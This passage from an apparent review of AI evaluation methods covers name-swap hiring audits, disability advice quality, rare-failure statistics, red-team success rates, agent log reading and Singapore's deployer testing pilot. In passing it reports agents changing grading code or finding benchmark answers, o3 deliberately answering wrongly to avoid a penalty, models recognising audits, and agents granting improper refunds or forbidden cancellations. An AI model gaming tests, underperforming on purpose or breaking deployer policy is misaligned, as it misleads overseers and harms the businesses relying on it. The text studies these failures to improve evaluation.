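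The study has other limits that the table does not show. Twelve profiles per use may include few borderline applicants, for whom a name is most likely to change the decision. The prompts were also short and contained no company details, and Karvonen and Marks had found little bias in that kind of setting. The study is good evidence against large effects of names on these models under these prompts. It cannot show that an employer's own tool is free of such effects, because that tool may have a long job description and a strict quota.

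### When models recognise an audit

A model's answers may change when a prompt looks like a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models their own earlier prompts and asked what the prompts were for. The models identified transparent audits as tests of fairness every time when choosing from a list, and 89% of the time when answering in their own words.

The models also gave equal ranks in all the transparent comparisons of race. This may be because a tie is the correct answer for two otherwise identical applications, not because the models detected the test and hid a preference. The instructions allowed ties, and the models gave equal ranks whenever applicants differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. Lukk also considers this explanation for the equal splits of money, but notes that a commitment to equal treatment should not weaken when the comparison is harder to see.

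Measuring whether models recognize a fairness test is difficult, because listing that answer as an option suggests it to them. When choosing from a list that included "a test of fairness", the models picked it for 70% of disguised audits, but also for 74% of control prompts that contained no demographic comparison. When they answered in their own words, they called only 2% of disguised audits and 5% of the controls fairness tests. No model described a single application as a fairness test unprompted, so a deployer can largely keep models from recognizing the test by sending the two copies of a résumé separately, among ordinary applications.

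### Small effects and random variation

Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) designed *AgentFairBench* to test what AI agents do, since most fairness benchmarks grade only what models write. They collected 7,909 decisions about hiring, lending and triage from four models, using names from six combinations of race and gender. Some prompts asked for a direct decision. Others told the model to reason first, to imagine a panel discussion, or to state whether it needed more information. Each decision was a single reply, and no agent searched a database or took any action, so the results provide little evidence about agents that work through many steps.

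The study's most useful contribution concerns random variation. A model may score the same résumé 70 on one run and 73 on the next. An early draft overstated bias by comparing the gap between the highest and lowest of six group scores with the gap between two repeated runs. The first gap was about 2.4 times the second, but the highest and lowest of six random numbers are, on average, further apart than two random numbers. For normally distributed scores, the expected gaps are 2.53 and 1.13 standard deviations, a ratio of 2.25, so the comparison itself produced nearly all of the apparent bias. The published version compares six groups with six repeated runs.

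After this correction, Morla and colleagues tested 34 combinations of model, use and prompt for a consistent difference between groups. Four showed one, all in hiring, and in each of them white men's names had the lowest average score. The gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring groups was 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. In one of the four, the model advanced 50% of applicants with white men's names and 65% of those with Black women's names, a ratio below the four-fifths mark. With only 24 profiles and five names per group, this justifies further testing but does not prove discrimination.

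These results are compatible with the null result of Vohra and Ravikiran, who used the 12 public hiring profiles from the same benchmark. A gap of 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 would be roughly 0.06 to 0.11 points on a five-point scale, close to the small rating advantage they found for Black names, which was not statistically significant after correction. Both studies suggest that names have at most a small effect on these models' hiring scores when prompts are short.

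### Why a null result for names leaves other cues untested

A name is a weak signal of race because it also suggests class and how familiar a person seems, and a model may not respond to it at all. In the 2023 tests of Claude 2, stating a person's race usually had a larger effect than leaving the model to infer it from a name. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and instead listed applicants as members of a college's alumni network. The models still treated applicants differently depending on whether the college was historically Black or mostly white, though such colleges may also differ in prestige.

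Dialect can have a different effect from either. Lukk describes an experiment by Hofmann and colleagues in which models expressed positive attitudes about African Americans when asked directly, but made strongly negative associations with text in African American English. A model that treats names evenly may still recommend worse jobs to someone who writes in that dialect. A name audit cannot detect this because it holds the writing constant.

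For *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés, keeping the work history the same within each pair, and had five models estimate each person's salary. As well as the name, title and pronouns, they changed the descriptions, so that a woman might be an "understanding" professional and a "people manager", and a man a "technical" professional and a "technical lead". Every model estimated higher salaries for the men, by 1.0% to 2.8% on average.

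The researchers then swapped these descriptions between men and women on 300 résumés, using four models in two recruiter roles. The male-coded wording raised the salary estimate in all eight cases, while a man's name, title and pronouns clearly did so in only four. A test of names alone would have missed part of the gap. Some of the wording effect may be legitimate, because a technical lead can earn more than a people manager. But if referees tend to describe equally able women in less technical terms, a model that gives higher estimates for technical wording will give those women lower ones.

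The wording of a job advertisement can matter too. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models played job seekers of different races and genders. The simulated Black job seekers showed the least interest in advertisements with coded exclusionary language, while gender made almost no difference. An audit using only one neutral advertisement would have missed this.

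Changing only the name can also reveal problems in tasks where the model doesn't score people. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) separated facts from evaluative language in nearly a million résumé summaries and found that names mainly affected the evaluative language. A recruiter who read the summaries could therefore get different impressions of two people with the same record.

### Politicians, countries and companies

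A model may prejudge countries and companies as well as people. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, put the names of politicians, countries and companies into sentences that already contained enough evidence for the right answer. In one sentence, a country's funding claims collapsed when partners asked for verification. The model should call the country "not credible" whether it is Sweden or Algeria.

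The audit covered 16 openly available models, three languages and 12 tasks, and produced 1.9 billion data points. For each sentence, the researchers calculated

bias = (score with this name − average score with all names)/standard deviation across names

On average, the models favoured left-wing over right-wing politicians, and Western countries and companies over those of the Global South. Larger models showed stronger bias, while training to follow instructions reduced it.

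Whether an entity scored above or below average often depended on the task. Financial companies scored above average when the models judged the quality of products (+0.10) but below average when they looked for regulatory violations (−0.14). Israel scored above average on three tasks and well below average on breaches of international law. Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in questions about people. Models were more accurate when the right answer matched a stereotype about race and class, but most were less accurate when it matched one about race and gender.

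A bank that uses a model to scan news about borrowers could therefore take no reassurance about false reports of violations from a favourable result on product quality. Despite the audit's size, its formula only compares each name with the others, so it shows which names a model favours but not how often a name turns a right answer into a wrong one. Elbouanani and colleagues also tested only short sentences and left out closed models such as GPT and Gemini.

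### Disability and the quality of advice

Identical answers can also be the wrong goal when a question mentions disability. A parent who asks how to support a child's education at home needs different advice if the child is blind. *AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025) paired 234 general questions like this with 2,106 versions that mentioned one of nine types of disability, and put both sets to 21 models. Another model graded the answers for accuracy, relevance and completeness, and a separate tool scored their emotional tone.

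The table shows how often the answer to the disability version scored at least 5% worse.

| Sector | Lower quality | More negative tone |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 48% | 50% |
| Healthcare | 43% | 56% |
| Media | 41% | 52% |
| Finance | 40% | 47% |
| Hospitality | 35% | 66% |
| Education | 34% | 59% |

These percentages count only the answers that got worse. A figure of 40% would show no overall disadvantage if another 40% of answers had improved. Similarly, 953 pairs favouring white names would mean little if 953 others had favoured Black names. For tone, chance alone could make nearly half the answers score lower. Panda and colleagues found a significant average drop in quality for Llama 3.1 8B on questions about visual impairment, but we cannot tell from the table which sector treats disabled people worst.

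The individual errors are more convincing. Models recommended captions to people who could not see and screen readers to people who could not hear. Larger models made fewer factual errors, and developers have since replaced most of the models tested, so error rates may have fallen. An audit that changes only a pupil's name would never produce such errors, so a school checking its AI tutor for them needs questions from disabled pupils and a grader who knows what a good answer is.

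## Stress tests for unfair and unsafe failures

Benchmarks and paired audits mostly report averages. One dangerous reply in 5,000 barely changes an average, but it matters a great deal to the patient who receives it. In a stress test, testers search for such failures using difficult inputs or changed conditions of use. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) explains that the aim of testing affects how testers use their budget. Testers estimating an average pick cases that let them do so efficiently, while testers looking for failures rerun prompts the model has already answered, in case the first round missed something.

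### Hazards of the model and hazards of the use

Model hazards carry over into every product that uses the model, unless something in the product prevents them. For example, a model that can explain to a novice how to make a toxic gas can also do so inside a school's AI tutor or a firm's recruitment tool. Use hazards come from a particular deployment. A wrong drug dose is dangerous in a clinic's reply to a patient but harmless in a crime novel.

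Developers are best placed to test for model hazards. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used a version of Anthropic's Claude that was trained only to be helpful. This version wrote requests for instructions on making ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A clinic could not obtain it, and probably employs nobody who could judge whether the instructions would work.

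The clinic is better able to test for wrong doses, because it knows which drugs it prescribes and whether a nurse reads each reply. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that deployers know best which risks matter, since their customers, industry and regulators determine what counts as a failure. Even so, some use hazards become apparent only through incidents after release.

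Some hazards are the responsibility of both the model's developer and the organization that uses it. A model's tendency to describe women in less technical terms is present in every product built on it, but someone loses out on a job because of it only when a recruiter relies on the description. The developer can test for the tendency, and the recruiter can test how it affects the shortlist.

### What a clean run can rule out

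Suppose a clinic draws 1,000 questions at random from its inbox and finds no dangerous reply. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean run of n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Drug safety specialists call this calculation the rule of three and use it when a trial records no cases of a suspected side effect, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes.

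| Random cases with no failure | Failure rate still possible | Failures still possible in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 600,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

The upper limit on a subgroup's failure rate depends only on that subgroup's cases. If 50 of the clinic's 1,000 questions came from patients over 80, finding no failures would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6% for them. Finding no failures in either of two small groups is therefore weak evidence that the tool is equally safe for both.

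The rule also assumes that the testers would notice a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which recommends the rule for samples above 30, warns readers not to accept a report of "no serious adverse effects" without asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If the clinic's reviewers catch only half of the dangerous replies, the limit doubles to 6/n. The cases must also be drawn at random from the use being tested, so questions from a weekday inbox can't be used to set a limit for a night-time crisis line.

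Confirming that a model is 99.999% accurate on a benchmark would take 300,000 randomly chosen cases without a failure. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) presents a method that requires fewer cases. It concentrates on the problems most likely to cause failures, then corrects the estimate for that selection.

### The same question asked 10,000 times

A model can refuse a dangerous request one time and comply the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often models switched between refusing and complying at different settings of temperature, which controls how random the answers are. The rate was 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Testing each prompt only once misclassified 7.6% of prompts.

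Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 undisguised harmful questions to five models. For each question, they took each model's most likely answer, then 10,000 random ones. For four of the models, the table gives the share of questions that produced at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
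| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples also affected which model looked safer. Llama produced harmful answers to fewer questions than Qwen at first, but to more after 1,000 samples per question.

Another model judged the answers, and even a tiny error rate matters at this scale. A judge that flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful would flag at least one answer to about 63% of questions, even if the tested model never gave a harmful one. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but one safe answer still does not show that the model will always answer that question safely.

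Asking every question 10,000 times is costly, so Angell and colleagues used a shortcut called importance sampling. They altered a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, sampled answers from that version, and corrected for the difference:

estimated risk = average of [harmful (1) or not (0)] × (answer's probability in the real model)/(its probability in the sampled version)

If half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and each of those is 5,000 times less likely to come from the real model than from the unsafe one, the estimated risk is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues could estimate risks of about that size from 500 samples. They also found that harmless rewording could change a question's risk by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording may be far off for another.

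To account for variation between questions, Jones and colleagues measured how likely each test question was to produce a harmful answer. They then extended the trend among the ten riskiest to predict how risky the worst question would be in a much larger set. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. That is precise enough to warn a developer of a problem, but not to set a narrow safety limit. The method also assumes that users' questions resemble the test questions, an assumption that fails if someone invents a new kind of attack.

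These methods require access to a model's internal workings or the probabilities of its answers, so they suit developers. A clinic that uses the model through the developer's servers usually doesn't have full access to either.

### Why attacks give no failure rate

In red teaming, people or other models act as attackers and try to make a system misbehave. They choose inputs that might work and often adapt after each attempt, so their inputs are not a random sample of ordinary use. If 40 of 100 attacks succeed, that does not mean 40% of users will see a harmful answer. Nor does the rule of three put an upper limit of 3% on the rate of harmful answers when all 100 attacks fail, because the next attacker may try something different.

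A successful attack proves that a failure is possible, which may be all a developer needs to know before fixing it. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) accept red teaming for this purpose but object to using attack success rates to rank systems or methods, because the rates often measure different things.

One comparison reported success rates of 31% for one attack method and 89% for another. The testers judged a single answer per request for the first method, but the most promising of 392 answers for the second. Even if each answer had only a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 would be 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. The two rates therefore could not show which method was stronger.

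Errors by the judge can also make equally safe systems look different. If a is the true success rate, the expected reported rate is

share of harmful answers caught × a + share of harmless answers wrongly flagged × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of the attacks on each of two systems succeed, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. For the first system, the judge catches 76% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones, so the measured attack success rate is 46%. For the second, the judge catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. A deployer comparing these rates would wrongly conclude that the first system was safer.

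The requests themselves may not be harmful either. One set of supposedly forbidden requests included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Counting a helpful answer to that as a safety failure makes a model look more dangerous than it is.

### Four ways to miss unfairness

Fairness tests have similar weaknesses. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues, 2024) reports four experiments in which a reasonable-looking test gave a misleading result. The experiments used small models or models from 2024, so how the tests failed matters more than the scores.

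In the first experiment, five models summarised 1,000 résumés for a social worker's job. GPT-4o wrote 250 résumés, and the researchers made four versions of each, with a white, Black, Asian and Hispanic name. Scores on ROUGE, a standard measure that counts words shared with a reference summary, were almost equal across the groups, with gaps of no more than 0.02. Llama 2 7B had the highest average score, so a firm might have chosen it.

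Another model then acted as the hiring manager and scored each applicant from the summary alone. With Llama 2's summaries, it selected white applicants about five percentage points more often than Black or Hispanic ones. With Gemma 2 2B's summaries, the largest gap was under two points. When Llama 2 summarised the résumés without seeing the names and the researchers added them afterwards, the gap fell from 5.2 points to 2.0, which suggests most of the gap came from the summaries. A five-point gap is about 13 of 250 applicants, and no human made a decision, so the experiment shows how the harm could arise but not how common it is. Such a gap could raise a question of disparate impact, but a test of the summaries' quality would not reveal it.

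ROUGE missed a difference between two summaries by a different model, which called "John Harris" dedicated and compassionate but "Diego Hernandez" only dedicated. Diego's summary had the better ROUGE score, but John got the interview. Comparing the summaries' length, tone and mentions of relevant qualities would have identified Gemma 2 as the fairer choice. *Bias in the Tails* later found that names mainly affect evaluative language in summaries, which supports the link between names and wording, but not the size of the effect on interviews.

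In the second experiment, seven models each wrote 1,000 hostile questions about a group of people, and four chatbots answered them with "women" as the group. An automatic tool scored the answers for toxicity. Llama 3 8B clearly looked like the least fair chatbot on all the questions combined, but the fairest on Mistral 7B's questions alone. A company that tested with only Mistral 7B's questions could have released the least fair of the four chatbots believing it was the fairest.

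The third experiment tested whether results from single questions hold in conversation. Zollo and colleagues placed hostile questions about gay people after zero, one, three or five ordinary exchanges about school mathematics or health. Gemma 2 9B seemed less biased than the smaller Gemma 2 2B when the hostile question came first, but more biased when it came after a conversation. The size of the effect varied with the subject and the attacker.

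This finding has the best support from newer models. *DyMT-ESB* (Hida, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Gemma 3, Qwen3, Olmo 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Another model wrote each user message in response to the last answer, steering towards a stereotype without stating it. Gemma 3 gave biased answers to 3.3% of single questions, while 20% of its five-turn conversations contained at least one biased answer. Much of that increase comes from having five chances to give a biased answer instead of one, since five independent chances of 3.3% would give about 16%. Bias also did not become steadily more likely with each turn.

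But in a further 8% to 11% of conversations, depending on the model, the first biased answer came between turns six and ten, so a five-turn test would have missed them. The method also affected how the models compared. Olmo 3 looked relatively biased in scripted conversations but less so when the user's messages responded to its answers. *TurnWise* (2026) found that answer quality can suffer too, and that even GPT-5 Chat can do worse in a conversation than on an equivalent single prompt.

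In the last experiment, Zollo and colleagues varied the guidance scale, a setting that users control, in the image generator Stable Diffusion 3. Lower values produce more novel images. They asked for pictures of white, Black, Asian and Latina women at values from 3 to 13 and used a classifier to score the sexualised content. At 3, the scores were similar for all four groups. From 7 upwards, the scores for Latina women were far higher than those for the other groups, which barely changed. A developer that tested only the lowest setting would have missed this difference.

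Later work on text found smaller effects from settings that control randomness. In *Position* (2026), more random sampling changed the rate of stereotyped words by −0.2 to +2.3 percentage points, depending on the group described. A shift of that size could still change a borderline result when combined with a different choice of prompts. *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers Nepali culture, found that agreement with biased statements rose from 0.36 to 0.43 as temperature rose from 0 to 1, while other measures of bias followed no simple pattern. These results support testing models at the settings people will use, but they do not replicate the finding about images.

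### Choosing a test that the system passes

When results depend this much on the test, a company can find one that makes a biased system look fair. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) calls this discrimination hacking, or d-hacking. The name comes from p-hacking, in which a researcher tries one analysis after another until a result appears statistically significant. A team can d-hack deliberately, or by accident if it tries several tests or models and reports the most favourable result.

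Black and colleagues tested four kinds of prediction model on mortgage data from Boston. They randomly split the data into training and test cases ten times and measured the gap between men's and women's selection rates each time. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, was the least fair on average, with a gap of 20 percentage points compared with 9 to 11 for the others. But on one split its gap was only 6.7 points, the smallest of the four. A lender could have made logistic regression look like the fairest model by reporting only that split.

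The chance that a biased system passes at least one test rises quickly with the number of attempts. If it has a 20% chance of passing each test, and the tests are independent, its chance of passing at least one of ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

Black and colleagues recommend that companies register their fairness tests in advance and document every analysis they run. They point out that US courts expect people who allege discrimination to show that a disparity is more than chance, and argue that companies claiming fairness should meet a similar standard. Registration would stop a company from choosing a test after seeing the results, but the company could still register a poor test, such as ROUGE, and miss the gap in interviews. Zollo and colleagues therefore also want tests to resemble the intended use, and suggest combining several red-teaming methods.

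### Reading what an agent did

Final scores leave out even more when a system acts as an agent, taking steps such as searching a database or issuing a refund. A coding agent that makes a small typo and one that deletes a whole branch of a project may both score zero. An agent can also break a rule and still reach the right result. Kirgis and colleagues therefore argue that evaluators should read the full log, including the agent's instructions, its actions, any recorded reasoning and the grading of its work.

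Their main example is an airline customer-service test with 50 tasks. An agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up bookings and must follow the airline's policy. The researchers used two language models to search the logs of 13 agents for flawed tasks, then checked the results by hand. They found errors in 25 tasks. Nine had answers that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had faults in the database or grading.

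The score was the share of tasks that an agent would complete correctly five times out of five. Without the flawed tasks, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Some increase was likely because the search for flaws began with tasks that almost every agent had failed. The specific errors found are stronger evidence, because they show that the original test counted flaws in its tasks as failures by the agents.

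The logs also showed a use hazard that was not visible in the overall scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Thirteen tasks are too few for a precise ratio, but such a difference would matter to an airline choosing between two agents with equal scores, because real customers will also press for exceptions to its policy.

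In other logs, agents found benchmark answers online or changed the code that graded their work. Logs may also contain signs that a model recognised it was being tested. In one case, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly because a high score would bring a penalty.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that better benchmarks would not remove the need for this reading, because designers cannot foresee every shortcut, especially as tasks become longer and agents more capable. The result may be all that matters in a finished job, but a test is meant to predict future behaviour, and a shortcut that worked in the test may fail or cause damage elsewhere.

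A stronger objection is that long logs require automated judges, which make mistakes and cost money. Kirgis and colleagues answer that spotting a defined behaviour in a log is easier than carrying out the task, and they want people to check a sample of the judge's labels. This works well for questions such as whether a refund exceeded the policy limit, but less well for questions about an agent's intentions, on which human reviewers may also disagree.

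The amount of checking should depend on the claim. If an airline wants to know whether its agent ever deletes bookings, one confirmed deletion is enough, so the search should accept false alarms to avoid missing a case. An estimate of how often the agent breaks policy needs logs drawn at random from real use, with both violations and non-violations labelled accurately. If 1,000 such logs contained no violations, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three.

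## Deployers' tests of finished applications

Benchmark scores, paired audits and stress tests can help a deployer choose a model. The deployer then has to test the application it has built or bought, with its own instructions, documents, filters and users, and usually has to write that test itself. Writing it takes five steps: describing the use, listing what could go wrong, building test cases, choosing a scorer, and setting a pass mark.

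### A test plan for a railway

*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) offers a method for the first two steps. The method, context specification, turns the concerns of people in an organisation into things an evaluator can observe. In the worked example, a hypothetical publicly owned rail operator with 1,000 employees is hiring rail operations controllers, a safety-critical job, across 20 regions. A purchased tool ranks the applicants, and human-resources staff can ask a chatbot about each one.

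To describe how the tool is used, the evaluation team maps the hiring process, reads the supplier's documents and interviews HR staff, hiring managers and senior leaders. A language model can summarise the company's policies, but the team has to talk to people to learn about shortcuts and time pressure. Staff at this company have many job applications to review and little time, and they are starting to trust the top-ranked candidates by default.

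Next, the team turns worries into constructs. A manager's question about whether the tool saves time or creates rework concerns productivity, and one about whether staff are losing critical skills concerns over-reliance. The team also describes how the tool could cause each problem. For example, a chatbot's summary might fix a screener's view of an applicant before the screener opens the application, or the ranking might not reflect skill at managing disruption. The team puts all this in a short context brief, along with what nobody knows yet, such as how often screeners overrule the ranking and whether the system records it. To answer some of these questions, the team has to watch staff at work, because testing the software alone is not enough.

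Holmes and colleagues do not set final metrics or pass marks, but the operator could take the test further using old applications. Experienced controllers would pick out strong applicants, and the operator would move 20 of them to the bottom of the tool's rankings. Screeners would then work through the rankings under normal time pressure, with half reading the chatbot's summary first and half reading the application first. The score could be the number of those 20 applicants that the screeners still select despite their low ranking.

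An operator that requires screeners to rescue 80% of cases has to decide before the test whether that pass mark applies to the score or to the bottom of the range of plausible true rates. If screeners rescue 16 of 20 cases, they score exactly 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. If they rescue 160 of 200, the score is the same, but the range narrows to between 74% and 85%.

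Nobody has yet shown that context specification works in a real organisation. Holmes and colleagues warn that many organisations lack the skills and accurate records it requires. In their example, the team lists job applicants among the people affected but interviews only people inside the company, so its idea of fairness would not include the views of anyone the tool had rejected.

### Singapore's pilot

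AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes how 17 organisations from 10 industries tested real applications. The foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot with IMDA in February 2025. They paired the deployers with 16 specialist testing firms. An outside firm had to test each application as a whole, not only the model inside it. Twelve applications were for an organisation's own staff and five were for people outside it.

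Each deployer chose the risks that mattered most to it. The most common was inaccuracy, chosen for 15 applications, followed by unsafe content and breaches of use-specific rules, chosen for nine each. Five deployers chose unfair bias, including MIND Interview, whose tool screens job candidates. Its testers compared selection rates by sex, race and the two combined. Checkmate, which runs a scam-checking service, worried that attackers would trick the service into calling fraudulent messages genuine.

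Testers used ready-made benchmarks on only five of the 17 applications. These benchmarks can test for toxic language or insecure code, because those faults look much the same in any application, but they contain no questions about a company's internal documents. According to the AI Verify Foundation, testers simulated unusual but innocent requests for ten applications, wrote test cases for the specific use for nine, and tried deliberate attacks on seven. Many testers combined these methods.

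Test data was the most common difficulty, affecting 13 of the 17. Few deployers had suitable past records, so testers often made their own cases. For a road safety chatbot, a language model wrote questions from the document that the chatbot searches. This is quick, but the questions may borrow the document's wording and cover only what it contains, whereas real drivers will use their own words and ask about things it omits. Another firm, Resaro, started with 100 ordinary queries for an anti-money-laundering assistant and added faults such as wrong numbers to them.

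Human experts helped at every stage, from narrowing down the risks and labelling test data to checking automated scorers and interpreting results. They also had to decide what each metric meant. For example, a "faithful" summary could mean one in which the source supports every statement, or only one that the source doesn't contradict. A summary that adds a plausible detail the source never mentions would meet only the second definition.

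Most testers had time for only a few hundred test cases. Many projects took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, although a few took hundreds of hours.

### A bank, a hospital and an airport

Standard Chartered's tool drafts emails to wealth-management clients for the bank's relationship managers. According to AI Verify Foundation's *StanChart X PwC Solutions* (2025), the bank gave the testing firm PwC 20 invented client profiles with two drafts for each, and the bank and PwC then created more, including unusual cases. An AI judge checked the drafts against the client's data and the bank's market views for invented or contradictory statements. PwC also turned the tool's instructions into a checklist, covering points such as promissory language, and measured how many requirements each draft met.

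To test consistency, PwC had the tool write several drafts from the same inputs and compared them by cosine similarity. This method converts each text into a list of numbers and measures how closely two lists, a and b, point in the same direction:

similarity = (a · b)/(|a| × |b|)

A score of 1 means they point the same way. The checklist is a good test of whether the tool follows the bank's instructions, but not of whether the instructions are right. The similarity score is weaker evidence, because five drafts that repeat the same false figure would score close to 1, and changing "5%" to "15%" in one of them might barely lower the score. The work took PwC about 520 hours and the bank about 100. The AI models used in testing cost only a few hundred dollars. The findings are confidential.

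Changi General Hospital's application summarises colonoscopy and tissue reports and recommends follow-up under a US guideline, according to AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025). The testing firm SoftServe had real patient records, but they needed new labels. It first compared the finished summaries with correct versions set by an expert, then added two checks inside the application that ordinary code could perform. One compared the facts the model had extracted, such as the number of polyps, with the correct facts. The other ran those facts through the guideline's decision tree and compared the result with the application's recommendation.

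These checks help locate a fault. If the model miscounts the polyps but its recommendation follows from the wrong count, the hospital needs to fix only the extraction. An overall quality score might hide the problem. A summary with nine correct facts and the wrong polyp count would score 90% if all ten facts had equal weight, so a doctor has to decide that this error fails the whole summary.

AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) reports two kinds of test on AskMax, Changi Airport's chatbot for travellers' questions. In one, PRISM Eval sent AskMax about 27,000 hostile prompts in six categories, including hate and illegal activities. An AI judge scored each reply from −2, a complete refusal, to +4, detailed harmful information. Only a score of 3 or more counted as a successful attack, so a reply that gave some harmful help could still pass.

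Guardrails AI simulated about 100 conversations with ordinary travellers on each topic. One automated judge split the chatbot's replies into claims and looked for each one in the airport's knowledge base. A second looked for toxic language, and a third for needless refusals, since a chatbot that refused everything would pass the attack test without helping travellers. The testers needed three or four rounds of adjustment before the judges' decisions matched what the airport wanted.

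Neither firm could tell the airport what score was good enough. PRISM Eval measured how many steps an attacker needed on average to get a harmful reply, but there is no accepted threshold for a public chatbot. Comparing AskMax with bare language models was of limited use, because AskMax also has filters and searches curated documents. The airport had to judge the results against its own expectations.

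### The starter kit

IMDA followed the pilot with voluntary guidelines. A 2025 draft covered false statements, undesirable content, data leaks and hostile prompts. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), the first full version, added biased decisions to these risks. It recommends testing an application's output and then its components, because a chatbot can give the right answer after retrieving the wrong document. It names no ready-made benchmark for biased decisions, because each use needs its own definition of fairness. Deployers can instead compare results across groups or run what amounts to a paired audit.

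The kit also sets no universal pass mark, because a diagnostic tool needs to be more accurate than a general enquiry service. However, AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* shows that the free software for running the tests grades each application from A to E. An A is not evidence that an application meets a clinic's own standard.

The suggested test sizes are at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. These are enough to find common faults but, by the 3/n rule, too few to rule out rare ones. On rare faults, the kit repeats an error from the pilot's report, that about 10,000 prompts will detect a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence. The chance of seeing at least one failure is actually

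1 − 0.9999¹⁰˒⁰⁰⁰ = 63%

A deployer would need to test about 92,000 prompts to have a 99.99% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in one of every 10,000 prompts. If it stopped at 10,000 prompts, it would miss the fault more than a third of the time.

The work has continued since the pilot. AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* announced that a second group of participants was already forming, and the foundation's *Resource Library* lists separate guidance on AI agents, updated with case studies in May 2026.

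### AI models as scorers

AI judges scored the output of 13 or 14 of the pilot's 17 applications, and human reviewers also scored 13 or 14. (The foundation's text and table disagree on which figure is which.) Having experts read 27,000 replies was impractical, but IMDA warns that AI judges can be inconsistent, favour longer answers and may have the same weaknesses as the application they are scoring.

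A deployer can correct for some of these errors if experts label a random sample of the output:

true failure rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate)/(share of failures caught − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a judge flags 8% of a bank's draft emails, and the experts' sample shows that the judge catches 90% of bad drafts and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. The true failure rate is then (8 − 5)/(90 − 5), or about 3.5%, and most of the flagged drafts are fine. The correction works only if the experts have seen enough bad drafts to measure the 90% and agree on which drafts are bad.

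*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) shows how badly an uncorrected AI judge can mislead. Agents built on GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, GPT-4.1 mini, handled 2,160 simulated conversations with airline and retail customers, and could change bookings and orders. Im scored every conversation in four ways. The benchmark's answer key mainly checked whether the database ended up as it should. An AI judge scored each conversation twice, first from the transcript alone and then with the company's policy as well. Finally, a simple rule that used no AI checked whether the task called for a change to the database and whether the agent had made one.

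The judge was reliable, giving the same verdict twice on 98.2% of conversations, but not valid, because it agreed with the answer key on only 56.2%. In nearly all the disagreements, the judge passed a conversation that the key marked as a failure. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations marked as failures. In one of them, the agent cancelled a booking at the customer's request, although the airline's policy did not allow it. The conversation ended politely, and the judge passed it.

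Two people then labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing any scores. They found 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change and 55 in which it had done everything right. The table shows how the scorers did on these, with the AI judges reading full transcripts.

| Scorer | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
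| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |
| Answer key | 0 | 9 |

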